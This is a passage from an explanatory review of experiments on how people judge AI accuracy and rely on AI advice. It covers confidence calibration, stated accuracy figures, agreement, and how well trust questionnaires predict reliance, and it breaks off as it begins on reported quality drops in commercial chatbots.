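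The experiment also did not test whether people notice a change in accuracy, because the overall share of correct labels stayed the same. At the end, participants estimated how often the labels had been right, but Peters and colleagues do not report the answers. Peters proposes combining the attention task with advice that gets worse over time and makes mistakes on one kind of shape. If people began to give those shapes more attention before they reported any decline, the attention task would have detected a change that their ratings had not.

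## When users judge accuracy from confidence scores, stated figures or agreement

The participants who judged shapes and pictures could check the advice against each image, but users of real tools often can't check an answer and may learn the outcome late or never. Until she learns the outcome, Ruth, the claims handler, has three other signs of her tool's accuracy: the confidence score next to each recommendation, the vendor's accuracy figure, and how often the tool agrees with her.

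Confidence scores, stated figures and agreement can stay the same when the tool gets worse. Suppose Ruth's tool shows an average confidence of 90%. Before the update, it was right on 90% of claims, so it was well calibrated. Now it is right on only 70%, but Ruth still sees an average confidence of 90%, so the tool is overconfident.

### An AI that shows 80% and is right 70% of the time

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether people notice a smaller gap than this. In the first of two online experiments, 126 people said whether photos came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. For each photo they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer with a confidence percentage, and answered again. In all three groups the AI was right on 70% of the photos, but its average confidence was 60% in the first group, 70% in the second and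 80% in the third.

After judging ten photos without feedback, participants rated their trust in the AI and said whether it was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. They then judged 30 more photos, which Li and colleagues used to measure reliance. The researchers did not ask participants how often the AI was right or whether its accuracy had changed. Its accuracy stayed the same throughout.

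Only 26% of the people with the overconfident AI identified it as overconfident, and 29% of those with the underconfident AI identified it as underconfident. Most people in both groups thought the AI was well calibrated.

The low detection rates mostly reflect how little participants could learn from ten photos without the answers. They had almost no chance of doing better. Even with the answer key, they would have seen an AI that showed 80% confidence get seven of the ten photos right, and an AI that really was 80% accurate would get seven or fewer right about a third of the time. Without the key, they could see only how often the AI agreed with them. People working alone got 65% of these photos right. If mistakes fall independently and evenly across the cities, they would agree with a 70% accurate AI on about 5.1 photos in ten, and with an 80% accurate one on about 5.6.

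The table gives the results of this experiment and of the second one, in which Li and colleagues told participants how well calibrated the AI was:

| Average confidence shown | Disclosed? | Trust in the AI's predictions (1 to 7) | Switch rate | Gain in accuracy from the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 4.99 | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | No | 5.17 | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | No | 5.22 | 70% | 7.2 points |
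| 60% | Yes | 4.42 | 45% | 7.0 points |
| 70% | Yes | 5.01 | 59% | 12.5 points |
| 80% | Yes | 4.42 | 46% | 8.0 points |

Without disclosure, stated trust did not differ significantly between the groups, but the switch rate differed by up to 29 points. This is one of the clearest gaps between trust and reliance in the research. Li and colleagues did not ask participants how often they had followed the AI or why, so the gap does not show that people's reliance shifted without their awareness. Most participants did not notice that the scores were too high or too low, but someone who followed the AI because it was 85% sure could probably have given that reason.

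Li and colleagues also report that people failed to use 73% of the correct advice even when the AI was well calibrated. This figure seems to include photos where the participant had already given the AI's answer and had nothing to switch to. If it covered only advice that contradicted the participant, people would have accepted 27% of the correct advice and 28% of the wrong advice, and their overall switch rate could not have been 57%.

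Correcting for this gives rough estimates, assuming that people's first answers were right 65% of the time whether or not the AI was right. When correct advice contradicted their first answer, people switched to it about three quarters of the time if the AI was well calibrated or overconfident, but only about half the time if it was underconfident. They switched to wrong advice about half the time if the AI was overconfident, and about a third of the time otherwise. Compared with well-calibrated scores, overconfident scores therefore led people to accept more wrong advice but no more correct advice.

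### What disclosure did

The second experiment had 126 new participants and the same three AIs. Before the first ten photos, each group read a description of its AI's calibration, with an example. For the overconfident AI, the example was a system that shows 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time. After each photo, participants learned whether their final answer was right, and after all ten, they learned how accurate the AI had been.

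This time, about three quarters of the participants with a miscalibrated AI identified the problem. However, these participants had all read the correct answer on a page that they had to keep open for at least ten seconds, and had ticked a box to confirm that they understood it. The question therefore mainly tested whether they remembered and believed the page.

Disclosure reduced the switch rate for the overconfident AI from 70% to 46%, but people's accuracy did not improve significantly. They accepted less of the AI's wrong advice, but also less of its correct advice.

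Users of the underconfident AI read about a system that shows 70% confidence and is right 90% of the time, which is a reason to follow it more. But their trust in its predictions was lower than in the first experiment, and their switch rate was about the same. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge machines by social rules, taking overconfidence for arrogance and low confidence for a lack of skill. People may also have reasoned that an AI whose confidence scores are wrong is probably wrong about other things. Participants who trusted the confidence scores less also tended to trust the predictions less.

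Li and colleagues ran the two experiments separately, so they did not randomly assign who received disclosure. The well-calibrated groups scored almost the same in both, which suggests the samples were similar. It also suggests that feedback on ten photos did little by itself, because the well-calibrated group received that feedback too. With more experience, people can learn to correct for bad scores. In *Learning to Trust*, they did so even when higher confidence meant the AI was less likely to be right.

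*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022) suggests that showing an AI as more confident than it is can improve people's final answers. Its researchers first trained a model to predict how people use advice, whereas Li and colleagues raised the average score by ten points without regard to how people would respond. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that users' self-confidence moved towards the confidence the AI displayed. An overconfident tool might therefore make Ruth surer of her own answers, which would make it harder to use her self-confidence to explain her reliance.

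### High confidence in wrong answers

An AI's confidence scores can be well calibrated on average without indicating which answers are wrong. If the AI is right on 70% of photos and shows 70% confidence for each, its scores are accurate but don't help a user decide which advice to reject.

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) studied AI confidence that does or doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. People answered, saw a simulated AI's answer with a phrase expressing high, moderate or slight confidence, and answered again. The AI got half the puzzles right, whereas people in a pilot study got about 26% right without help.

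Fregosi and colleagues call a recommendation calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated if it was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence. Every participant saw both kinds. Their accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles with calibrated recommendations and by 2 points on puzzles with miscalibrated ones.

Part of this difference follows from the definitions. Someone who accepts all highly confident advice and ignores the rest will do well on the calibrated puzzles and badly on the miscalibrated ones. What the experiment measured was how strongly people followed the confidence phrases. Converted from the published odds into percentages, the results are:

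| | AI highly confident | AI slightly confident |
|---|---|---|
| Moved from a wrong first answer to the AI's correct one | 65% | 14% |
| Gave up a correct first answer when the AI was wrong | 32% | 12% |

The word "slightly" seems to have removed most of the benefit of correct advice. Some of the difference may come from the puzzles, though. Everyone saw the same puzzles with the same advice in the same order, so the puzzles with hesitant correct advice may have had solutions harder to recognise. Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend randomising the order in future studies.

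After each puzzle, participants rated how useful the AI's support had been, from one to four. The average was 2.48 for highly confident advice and 1.87 for slightly confident advice. Calibrated advice scored 2.21 and miscalibrated advice 2.09, a small but statistically significant difference. Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people sensed the mismatch between confidence and correctness, even if they couldn't put it into words.

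The ratings can't establish that participants noticed the AI's calibration without being aware of it. People can sometimes tell that a solution to a logic puzzle is right when they see it, and they may find a confident, correct solution especially useful without sensing anything about calibration. Fregosi and colleagues did not ask participants whether the AI's confidence matched its accuracy, how often it was right, or how much they trusted it.

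Confidence scores can be least informative when users disagree with an AI and most need help deciding whether to accept its answer. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), 23 human experts worked with 16 AI agents in 24 quiz matches. When the humans and the AI disagreed, the AI's reported confidence was little better than chance as a guide to whether to accept its answer.

### A stated accuracy figure

Vendors may also publish one accuracy figure for a whole system. It usually comes from held-out data, which are examples that developers exclude from training and use for testing. The figure may not hold for the cases people use the system on, and it may describe an earlier version.

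Research on how people weigh a stated accuracy figure against their own experience goes back to Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*. They ran large randomised experiments with laypeople, varying the model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed. They asked participants how much they trusted the model and counted how often participants changed a prediction to match the model's. Both kinds of accuracy affected trust, and the effect of the stated figure depended on what people had observed. The researchers did not measure whether people thought the model's accuracy had changed.

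A vendor's claim of 90% accuracy could therefore lose its influence on Ruth once she sees the tool perform worse. Until she learns the outcomes, she may have no reason to doubt the claim.

In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin showed people several indicators of a model's performance together. The model's confidence affected how accurate people believed it to be, but its stated and observed accuracy generally had more effect on their trust and on whether they followed its predictions. Asking people only how accurate they thought the model was would have given a misleading picture of why they relied on it.

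People may also misjudge what a high accuracy figure implies for their own decisions. Suppose a system answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and a user overrules it on one question in five. If the user can't tell which of the system's answers are wrong, the final answers will be right 77% of the time (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05), compared with 95% if the user always followed the system. Researchers have found that people shown a high accuracy figure tend to follow the system less often than the figure warrants.

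### Agreement with the user's own answers

People who have no feedback or stated accuracy figure can compare the system's answers with their own. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested whether people use agreement as a sign of accuracy. Participants read profiles from real speed-dating events and predicted whether one person wanted to see the other again. They answered before and after seeing a model's prediction.

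In the first experiment, 301 people began with 20 cases that people in a pilot study had felt sure about. At least 80% of the pilot participants had given the same answer to each case, but that answer was wrong for six of them. Lu and Yin created three models that were each right on 14 cases. One agreed with the majority on all 20 cases, another on 14 and the third on eight. Here is how the first and third compare:

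| | Cases | Model that always agrees | Model that agrees on eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people are right | 14 | Right on 14 | Right on 8 |
| Most people are wrong | 6 | Right on 0 | Right on 6 |
| Total | 20 | Right on 14 | Right on 14 |

Participants then judged ten harder cases, on which all three models gave the same advice. People whose model had agreed with them more often earlier switched to its answer more often, both when the advice was right and when it was wrong. Switch rates in the highest and lowest agreement groups differed by about half a standard deviation.

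Lu and Yin also asked participants to guess the model's accuracy on the first 20 cases. People who had agreed with the model more often guessed higher and reported more trust, although the models were equally accurate. Perceived accuracy, stated trust and reliance all changed together, in response to agreement rather than accuracy.

The model that always agreed was the least useful of the three on the first 20 cases. A typical user would have got the same 14 cases right without it, and it could not have corrected any of the six mistakes. The model that agreed on eight cases was right on all six that the user would have got wrong, but it was wrong on six that the user would have got right, and the user would have had to reject those answers.

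Agreement is a weak sign of accuracy even when a user and a system make unrelated mistakes. For a choice between two answers, if the user is right with probability h and the system with probability a,

chance of agreement = h × a + (1 − h) × (1 − a)

Suppose Ruth's first answer is right on 80% of claims. She would agree with a 90% accurate tool on 74% of claims and with a 70% accurate one on 62%, so a 20-point fall in accuracy would lower agreement by 12 points. If she guessed and was right on 50% of claims, agreement would stay at 50% whatever the tool's accuracy.

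When a tool shares its user's mistakes, their agreement can rise even as the tool's accuracy falls. Suppose the new version of Ruth's tool learned from past decisions by handlers like her. Out of 100 claims, it makes the same 20 mistakes as Ruth and ten more of its own. They are both right on 70 claims and both wrong on 20, so they agree on 90. The tool's accuracy has fallen from 90% to 70%, while its agreement with her has risen from 74% to 90%. If she judges the tool by agreement, she will conclude that the update improved it.

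In the quiz matches, experts were also more likely to miss a correct AI suggestion when another AI suggestion agreed with their wrong first answer.

In Lu and Yin's second experiment, 466 people learned after the first 20 cases that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. From then on, their reliance depended on that figure, and their earlier agreement with the model had no significant overall effect.

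Among people whose model was 80% accurate, those who had agreed with it more often still considered it more competent, more reliable and easier to understand, but they relied on it no more than the others did. Lu and Yin suggest that someone who often disagrees with a model and then learns that it was 80% accurate may start to doubt their own ability. That would give them a reason to follow the model more without thinking more highly of it. Nobody asked participants in this experiment to estimate the model's accuracy, since they had just seen the figure.

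In a third experiment, again without feedback, people guessed their own accuracy as well as the model's. The experiment varied how sure people felt when they agreed with the model and how sure they felt when they disagreed. Disagreement on cases people felt sure about reduced their reliance only if they had also felt sure when they agreed. The difference between people's two guesses showed a similar pattern to their reliance, which fits the finding from the ship task that people compare an aid's accuracy with their confidence in themselves.

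This last result is less certain. The groups differed in how often they agreed with the model, so Lu and Yin analysed only the people who had agreed with it on eight cases or fewer, 308 of the 402. Selecting people by what they did after random assignment can make the groups differ in other ways.

### A poor adviser in a lie-detection task

Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, combined several of these problems by giving people advice that was sometimes worse than guessing. Their 545 participants read five transcripts from *To Tell the Truth*, an American game show from the 1950s in which three contestants claim to be the same person and two are lying. For each transcript, participants picked the contestant they thought was genuine, then saw an AI's choice and could keep their own answer or submit the AI's.

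The advice came from real guesses by GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. The researchers selected transcripts in which one, two or three out of five guesses were right, so an adviser's accuracy was 20%, 40% or 60%. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. Half of the participants learned the adviser's accuracy before choosing.

| Adviser's accuracy | Switched, accuracy hidden | Switched, accuracy disclosed | Change in accuracy, hidden | Change in accuracy, disclosed |
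|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | +0.4 points |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | +10 points | +10 points |

The switching figures are shares of all transcripts, including those where the AI agreed with the participant, so the same behaviour would give higher switch rates in other studies.

When the adviser's accuracy was hidden, people followed each of the three advisers about equally often. At the end, Bhattacharya and colleagues asked people how many of the AI's five guesses had been right. This question measured perceived accuracy rather than trust, but not whether people noticed a change, since each person had only one adviser. The median answer was three out of five for every adviser, which was correct for the best one and far too high for the worst.

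In this task, the rate of agreement gave participants no useful information about an adviser's accuracy, so they could judge it only by what they expected of AI in general. Their first answers were right on 28% of the transcripts paired with the adviser that was 20% accurate, and on 37% of those paired with the adviser that was 60% accurate. If their mistakes and the AI's were independent and spread evenly over the contestants, they would have agreed with either adviser on about 1.7 transcripts out of five.

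This also explains why disclosing the adviser's accuracy changed behaviour only when the figure was low. Learning that the adviser was right 60% of the time confirmed what people already expected, and they switched about as often as before. Learning that it was right only 20% or 40% of the time made them switch less. A specific figure therefore reduced reliance on poor advice, whereas Peters and Scharlau's general instruction to stay sceptical made almost no difference.

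However, disclosing the adviser's accuracy did not clearly make people with the worst adviser more accurate. Those who didn't know its accuracy fell from about 31% correct to 26%, a significant loss, while those who did know stayed at about 25%. The two groups' final scores were almost the same, and the informed group had less accuracy to lose because it started closer to the adviser's own 20%. The evidence that disclosure helped is stronger for the 40% adviser, where the informed group ended with significantly more correct answers (44% compared with 38%).

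Bhattacharya and colleagues also tested whether the timing of their question about the AI's accuracy mattered. In additional groups of 30 people, they asked it before participants saw the AI's guesses, and they paid participants for correct estimates. The estimates were still around three out of five, but for the 20% adviser, asking first significantly changed how often people switched to its guesses. The main experiment avoided this by asking afterwards, though its answers may partly reflect what people had just decided to do.

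## How well trust questionnaires predict reliance

Studies that collect trust ratings and decisions from the same people suggest that the ratings predict reliance only slightly better than chance. Suppose Ruth, the claims handler, rates her trust in the tool at six out of seven, and a colleague rates his at three. Guesses that the person with the higher rating follows the tool's advice more often would be right only slightly more than half the time.

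Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) ran one of the larger tests, which 298 people completed, in *Not All Trust is the Same*. Participants imagined working in a university's student support office. They saw the grades, family background and tuition debts of 15 second-year students and judged whether each was likely to graduate or drop out. The records came from a real data set, so the researchers knew whether each student had graduated or dropped out.

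An AI system also made a prediction for each student. The researchers had fixed its answers in advance so that 11 of the 15 were right (73%), close to the 70% that people scored in a pilot study. Participants got no feedback until the end.

In the one-step version, 152 people saw the AI's prediction straight away and decided once. In the two-step version, 146 people gave their own answer first, saw the prediction and then answered again, which let the researchers calculate a switch rate. About half of each group also saw an explanation highlighting the three facts about the student that best supported the prediction.

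After the last student, everyone filled in a shortened Human-Computer Trust questionnaire about the system's reliability and technical competence. Trust averaged 3.22 on a scale from one to five. The agreement rate averaged 73% and the switch rate 35%.

Stated trust had a correlation of 0.25 with both the agreement rate (95% interval 0.14 to 0.35) and the switch rate (0.09 to 0.39). A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relationship, and 1 means a perfect one in which both measures rise together. At 0.25, trust accounts for about 6% of the variation in agreement rates. If both measures roughly follow a bell curve, the more trusting of two randomly chosen people would have the higher agreement rate about 58% of the time.

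Even this weak link does not show that trust led people to follow the AI, because they answered the questionnaire after making their decisions. Some people may have reported high trust because the AI kept giving the answer they already had in mind, much as people in the speed-dating task judged a model by how often it agreed with them.

### What affected one measure and not the other

Spillner and colleagues also tested what raised or lowered each measure:

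| | Stated trust | Agreement rate | Acceptance of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering before seeing the advice | No overall effect | Slightly higher, not significant (p ≈ 0.06) | Higher |
| Rating one's own knowledge of the subject higher | Higher | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Seeing explanations | Higher in the two-step version, slightly lower in the one-step version | No clear effect | No clear effect |

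The published results imply that people in the two-step version accepted roughly 56% of the wrong predictions, compared with 45% in the one-step version. Earlier research suggested the opposite, that committing to an answer first makes people less likely to accept bad advice. Spillner and colleagues found that people who had already spent time on their own answer were more open to the AI's answer. Everyone saw the same four wrong predictions, so other cases might give a different result.

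A company that compared the two versions only by trust ratings would have missed this increase in over-reliance. The result also complicates research, because researchers need a first answer to calculate the switch rate, and asking for one seems to change how people respond to advice.

The result for knowledge is weaker evidence that trust and reliance are separate. A one-point rise in self-rated knowledge was associated with at most 0.24 points more trust, or just under 0.4 standard deviations. If trust and agreement correlate at 0.25, that extra trust would raise the agreement rate by only about one percentage point, which an experiment of this size would probably not detect.

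### Pooled estimates

A correlation of 0.25 is slightly higher than most studies have found. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023), a doctoral dissertation, collects 25 correlations between trust and reliance from ten studies of automation and reports a weighted average of 0.15. Weighting the listed values by sample size gives about 0.16, so the method of averaging makes little difference.

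The individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, but the highest came from a sample of six people and the lowest from a sample of 18. Patton also notes that one study reported the value of its significant correlation but not that of a non-significant one. If other researchers did the same, the true average is lower.

Trust may be a better predictor of how closely people check a system than of whether they follow it. In the studies Patton reviewed that recorded eye movements, people who trusted the automation more looked at it less (average correlation −0.31), but that average comes from only three correlations and 41 people.

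Patton and Wickens's (2024) review of this literature, *The relationship of trust and dependence*, also found a low correlation between trust and reliance across people. In experiments that varied the automation's accuracy, higher accuracy raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised reliance.

Those two findings answer different questions. A correlation across people shows whether those who trust a system more also follow it more, but not whether one person's reliance falls when their trust does. Suppose Ruth rates her trust in a tool at six but switches to its answer in only 40% of disagreements, because she knows claims well. Her colleague is new, rates his trust at four and switches in 60%. After a bad update, both lower their rating by one point and their switch rate by 15 percentage points. Trust and reliance fall together for each of them, even though Ruth still trusts the tool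 more and follows it less than her colleague does.

To learn what happens after a system gets worse, researchers have to follow the same people through the change. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) reviewed six studies in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* and concluded that falls in stated trust do not consistently bring matching falls in reliance. But only one of the six deliberately exposed people to AI errors, so the review adds little to the evidence from experiments in which an aid's accuracy rises or falls.

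### How much of the gap is noise

The main objection to these low correlations is that noisy measurements hide a real link between trust and reliance. Ruth might answer the same questionnaire differently tomorrow without having changed her mind, and her switch rate would also differ over another ten claims.

Psychologists describe this noise with a number from 0 to 1, which is the correlation expected between two equivalent measurements of the same people. They call it reliability, but "consistency" avoids confusion with the accuracy of an AI system. The standard formula is

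observed correlation = true correlation × √(consistency of the first measure × consistency of the second)

If the true correlation is 0.50 and the two measures have consistencies of 0.6 and 0.5, the observed correlation will be 0.50 × √0.30, or about 0.27. A study could therefore report a correlation close to what Spillner and colleagues found even if the true correlation were twice as strong.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much agreement rates would vary by luck alone. From the agreement rate and the final accuracy, participants must have accepted about 82% of the correct predictions and 51% of the wrong ones. If everyone had exactly these chances of accepting each prediction, their agreement rates over 15 students would have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was 12.5 points.

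Luck could therefore account for about three quarters of the variation in agreement rates, which would make the consistency of the agreement rate about 0.25. Even if the questionnaire measured trust perfectly, the true correlation would then be 0.25 ÷ √0.25, or 0.50. This probably overcorrects, because some students must have been easier to judge than others, which would reduce the variation due to luck.

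The same check on the switch rate gives a lower corrected correlation, about 0.37. Participants disagreed with the AI on about six students each, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 19 points. The observed standard deviation was 26 points, which makes the consistency about 0.45. The switch rate is less noisy here, even though it is based on few students per person, because people differed more in how readily they changed their answers than in how often they ended up agreeing.

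So the objection is largely right about this experiment, and the correlation between trust and reliance is probably higher than 0.25. But even if the true correlation were 0.37 to 0.50, trust would account for at most a quarter of the variation in reliance. Correcting Patton's pooled average of 0.15 for consistencies of 0.6 and 0.5 raises it only to about 0.27.

The correction also doesn't improve predictions made from the noisy scores alone. If Ruth's manager used a trust survey to identify which handlers were approving claims without checking them, the observed correlation would still limit how accurate the predictions could be.

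### Why some studies report correlations above 0.8

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) reports correlations of 0.80 to 0.95 between trust and the switch rate. Members of the public answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. Each person did 30 problems, answering each one before and after seeing the AI's advice. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10, and the researchers compared that rating with the person's behavior on the next problem.

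The correlations are high mainly because the researchers grouped the disagreements by the rating that preceded them and calculated one switch rate for each rating. Averaging over many decisions removes most of the noise.

Suppose people switch to the AI's answer in 30% of disagreements when their trust is 0, and this rate rises by four percentage points for each point of trust, reaching 70% when trust is 10. The average switching rates at the 11 trust ratings lie on a straight line, so their correlation with trust is 1. For the same behaviour, the correlation between trust and individual decisions is only about 0.2 if the ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, because each decision is either a switch or not.

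On average, trust ratings help predict what people will do next. When the doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. But the correlation for individual decisions was low, so nobody could use one trust rating to predict one decision with much confidence.

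Pooling also mixes differences between people with changes in each person's trust. The pattern may come from the differences between people, because someone who distrusts the AI throughout contributes most of their decisions to the low ratings. Srinivasan and Thomason collected 30 ratings from each person, so further analysis of their data could separate the two.

The correlation between trust and reliance can change sign depending on how participants are grouped. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking, people who trusted an AI system more were more likely to agree with it, with a correlation of 0.43 across all participants. Within each of the three versions of the system, which differed in how they explained their advice, the correlation was negative, between −0.17 and −0.35.

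This can happen if people agreed more with the versions they trusted more, while within each version the less trusting people agreed more. One participant's comment, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed", suggests a reason, since someone who checks good advice will often end up agreeing with it.

However, these correlations can all be right only if differences between the three versions account for more than half of the variation in both trust and agreement. Changing the explanation would rarely have such a large effect, so it seems at least as likely that one of the correlations has the wrong sign.

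### Whether people know how much they follow advice

People answer a trust questionnaire with their general opinion of a system, but Raees and Papangelis point out that reliance involves a judgement about each case. People's reports of how far they followed the advice should therefore match their behaviour more closely than their trust ratings do.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) compared people's reported reliance on an AI with their actual reliance in three experiments. Participants played clinicians and classified images of tissue by whether dark or light cells were more common. For 60 images, they saw a recommendation that they believed came from an AI. It was right on 50 and wrong on the other ten, all of which had 40% of one colour and 60% of the other. At the end, participants rated from one to nine how far they had followed the AI. These ratings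 were compared with how often they had made the AI's mistakes on those ten images.

The researchers also asked participants how much they trusted AI in healthcare and what percentage of the recommendations had been wrong. The correct answer was 16.7%.

| Experiment | People with AI advice | Correlation of reported with actual following | Correlation of trust with actual following | Average estimates of the AI's error rate |
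|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 175 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 22% to 35% |
| 2 | 198 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 21% to 24% |
| 3 | 165 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 19% to 20% |

People who followed the AI's wrong advice more often generally knew that they had followed the AI more. In all three experiments, people's reports of how much they had followed the AI matched their behaviour better than their stated trust did, partly because the trust question was about AI in healthcare in general, not the system they had just used.

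A correlation of around 0.5 shows that participants had some knowledge of their own behaviour, but not that they knew how much they followed the AI. If everyone had rated this two points too low, the correlation would be the same. Their ratings also covered the AI's advice as a whole, whereas the researchers counted only the ten images on which it was wrong. Someone who classified the other 50 images by eye would have agreed with the AI on most of them, and could reasonably have reported following it either a lot or very little.

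The question also did not cover change over time. In the first experiment, participants who knew nothing about the AI's accuracy repeated more of the AI's mistakes on the last five of the ten images than on the first five. They gave only one rating, at the end, so it could not show whether they had noticed that they were becoming more compliant.

People's estimates of the AI's error rate were fairly close to the truth, though slightly too high on average. The averages for the second and third experiments exclude the 7% to 19% of each group who said they had seen no errors. The estimate of 35% in the first experiment came from people who had been told that 80% of the recommendations were correct. Their answers varied much more than those of the other groups, so some may have entered the AI's accuracy instead of its error rate.

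Estimating the AI's error rate accurately did not keep people from following its wrong advice. In the first experiment, the group given no information about the AI's accuracy made the best estimate, 22%, but made the same mistake as the AI on 29% of the images it got wrong. The group told that 20% of the recommendations were wrong made the same mistake on only 13% of those images.

The AI also influenced people after the researchers switched it off. In the third experiment, participants classified another 25 images without help. On the kind of image the AI had got wrong, people who had never had its advice made mistakes 6% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had used it without a warning and 15% for those who had read a warning. Participants could have accurately reported how far they followed the recommendations without knowing that the AI had changed how they judged images on their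 own. The researchers did not ask about this.

### Beliefs about accuracy and the choice to delegate

Perceived accuracy might predict reliance best when people have to decide before they see the AI's answer, because they can't judge whether the answer looks right. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people decided in this way whether to answer each problem themselves or let the AI answer for them. They did ten problems in each of three tasks, which were finding grammar mistakes, planning a trip and answering questions about pictures. They earned a bonus for doing well.

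The AI was right on 30% of the grammar problems, 60% of the travel problems and 90% of the picture questions. After each problem, participants saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right on the next one.

People delegated more when they thought the AI was more accurate. The published coefficients, about 1.6 to 1.8, imply that someone who raised their estimate of the AI's accuracy from 30% to 90% might go from delegating half the time to delegating about 73% of the time. This effect is clear, but much weaker than it would be if people simply picked whoever they thought was more likely to be right. Under that rule, someone who expected to get 60% of the answers right themselves would go from never delegating to always delegating.

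Self-confidence explains some of the remaining differences in reliance. Among people with the same estimate of the AI's accuracy, those with more self-confidence delegated less. Biswas and colleagues conclude that beliefs about the AI mattered more than confidence, but the coefficients (1.92 for beliefs and −1.54 for confidence) are too close in size to show which mattered more.

Estimates also carried over from one task to the next. When someone's final estimate in one task was ten points higher, their first estimate in the next was about three points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat this as a failure to start afresh, though it may be sensible to expect a system that does one thing well to be somewhat better than average at another. If the vendor added a new function to Ruth's tool, how much she used it before she had seen it work would depend partly on her opinion of the old one.

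The experiment also gives some evidence on whether people know how their opinions change. Before each task, participants said how accurate they would think the AI was if its next answer was right, and if it was wrong. Under Bayes' rule, these answers imply how far each participant's estimate should move after every problem. The estimates moved in the predicted direction, but only about half as far.

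So people seem to have expected to revise their opinions more than they did. The size of the gap is uncertain because noise affects this result too. If people partly guessed their answers to the hypothetical questions, the calculated changes would contain errors, and the actual changes would follow them less closely even if people updated exactly as they expected to. The finding is about how opinions change and does not test whether people noticed a change in how often they delegated.

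### Whether asking about trust changes behaviour

Asking people whether they trust a system could change how much they rely on it. Psychologists call this the question-behaviour effect. Someone who has just ticked "I trust this system" may follow its next recommendation to be consistent, and someone who had never thought about trusting it may start to have doubts. If the effect were strong, studies that measure both trust and reliance would tell us little about people who aren't asked about their trust.

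In *Questioning trust in AI research*, Schrills, Franke and colleagues (2026) asked 149 people to judge patterns of simple shapes with the help of an AI. Participants answered a short or long trust questionnaire before either the first or the second block of decisions. Neither the timing nor the length of the questionnaire affected how often people agreed with the AI or how long they took. Correlations between trust and reliance were again low. People followed the AI at a rate that matched the accuracy figure the researchers had given them.

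Srinivasan and Thomason compared people who rated their trust after every science question with people who never did. The switch rate was 48.6% in the first group and 49.9% in the second. The first group accepted wrong advice 34.8% of the time, and the second 37.2%.

These results agree with those of Schrills and colleagues, but they don't rule out a moderate effect. Srinivasan and Thomason generally had 30 people in each group for this task. If people's switch rates varied about as much as in the university experiment, the margin of error for the difference would be more than ten percentage points either way.

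Trust questionnaires seem to have relatively little effect on how people use a system, but other questions may have more. Asking for accuracy estimates early changed how people used the worst adviser in the lie-detection task, and asking for a first answer seems to have changed behaviour in the university experiment. Asking people directly whether a system has changed may also affect how they use it.

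### Why national surveys cannot show unawareness

A national survey can show more people using AI while fewer say they trust it. The two trends may come from different people, so this apparent gap between trust and reliance can't support the conclusion that people are coming to depend on AI without realising it.

In an invented country of 100 adults, 40 use AI and 50 say they trust it. A year later, 60 use it and 40 trust it. The 20 new users never trusted AI, and started because their employers had built it into their work software. The ten people who lost trust have never used AI, but have read about its mistakes in the news. The original 40 users haven't changed. Use has risen by half and trust has fallen by a fifth, yet nobody has become more reliant on AI without knowing it.

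Even if the same people used AI more and trusted it less, they might have good reasons. Someone might use a chatbot every day because it saves time, but check every answer because it is often wrong. Surveys usually count that person as a user, but using AI is not the same as relying on it. A worker who accepts one recommendation a week without reading it may rely on AI more than someone who opens a chatbot 20 times a day and rejects most of its suggestions.

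People can also interpret the same question differently from one survey to the next. When asked about "AI", they may think of the tool they use at work one year and of faked videos or job losses the next. Their reported trust in "AI" could then fall even if their opinion of that tool stayed the same.

To find out whether people's reliance on a particular AI system had changed without their knowledge, researchers would have to ask the same people more than once whether they were accepting more of its answers, and compare their replies with records of how many they had accepted.

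## Quality drops in commercial chatbots and coding assistants

Companies that run chatbots and coding assistants have the records for such a comparison but seldom publish them. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a product's accuracy has changed, because millions of people bring it different tasks and nobody grades the answers. The best available substitute for an experimenter's schedule of accuracy changes is a postmortem, a company's own account of what went wrong and when.

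Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, confirmed in two postmortems that users' complaints about lower quality had a real cause. OpenAI investigated a similar wave of complaints about Codex, its coding assistant, and found no large fault.

### Three faults in August and September 2025

In early August 2025, some users began to report that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three problems in the systems that run the models.

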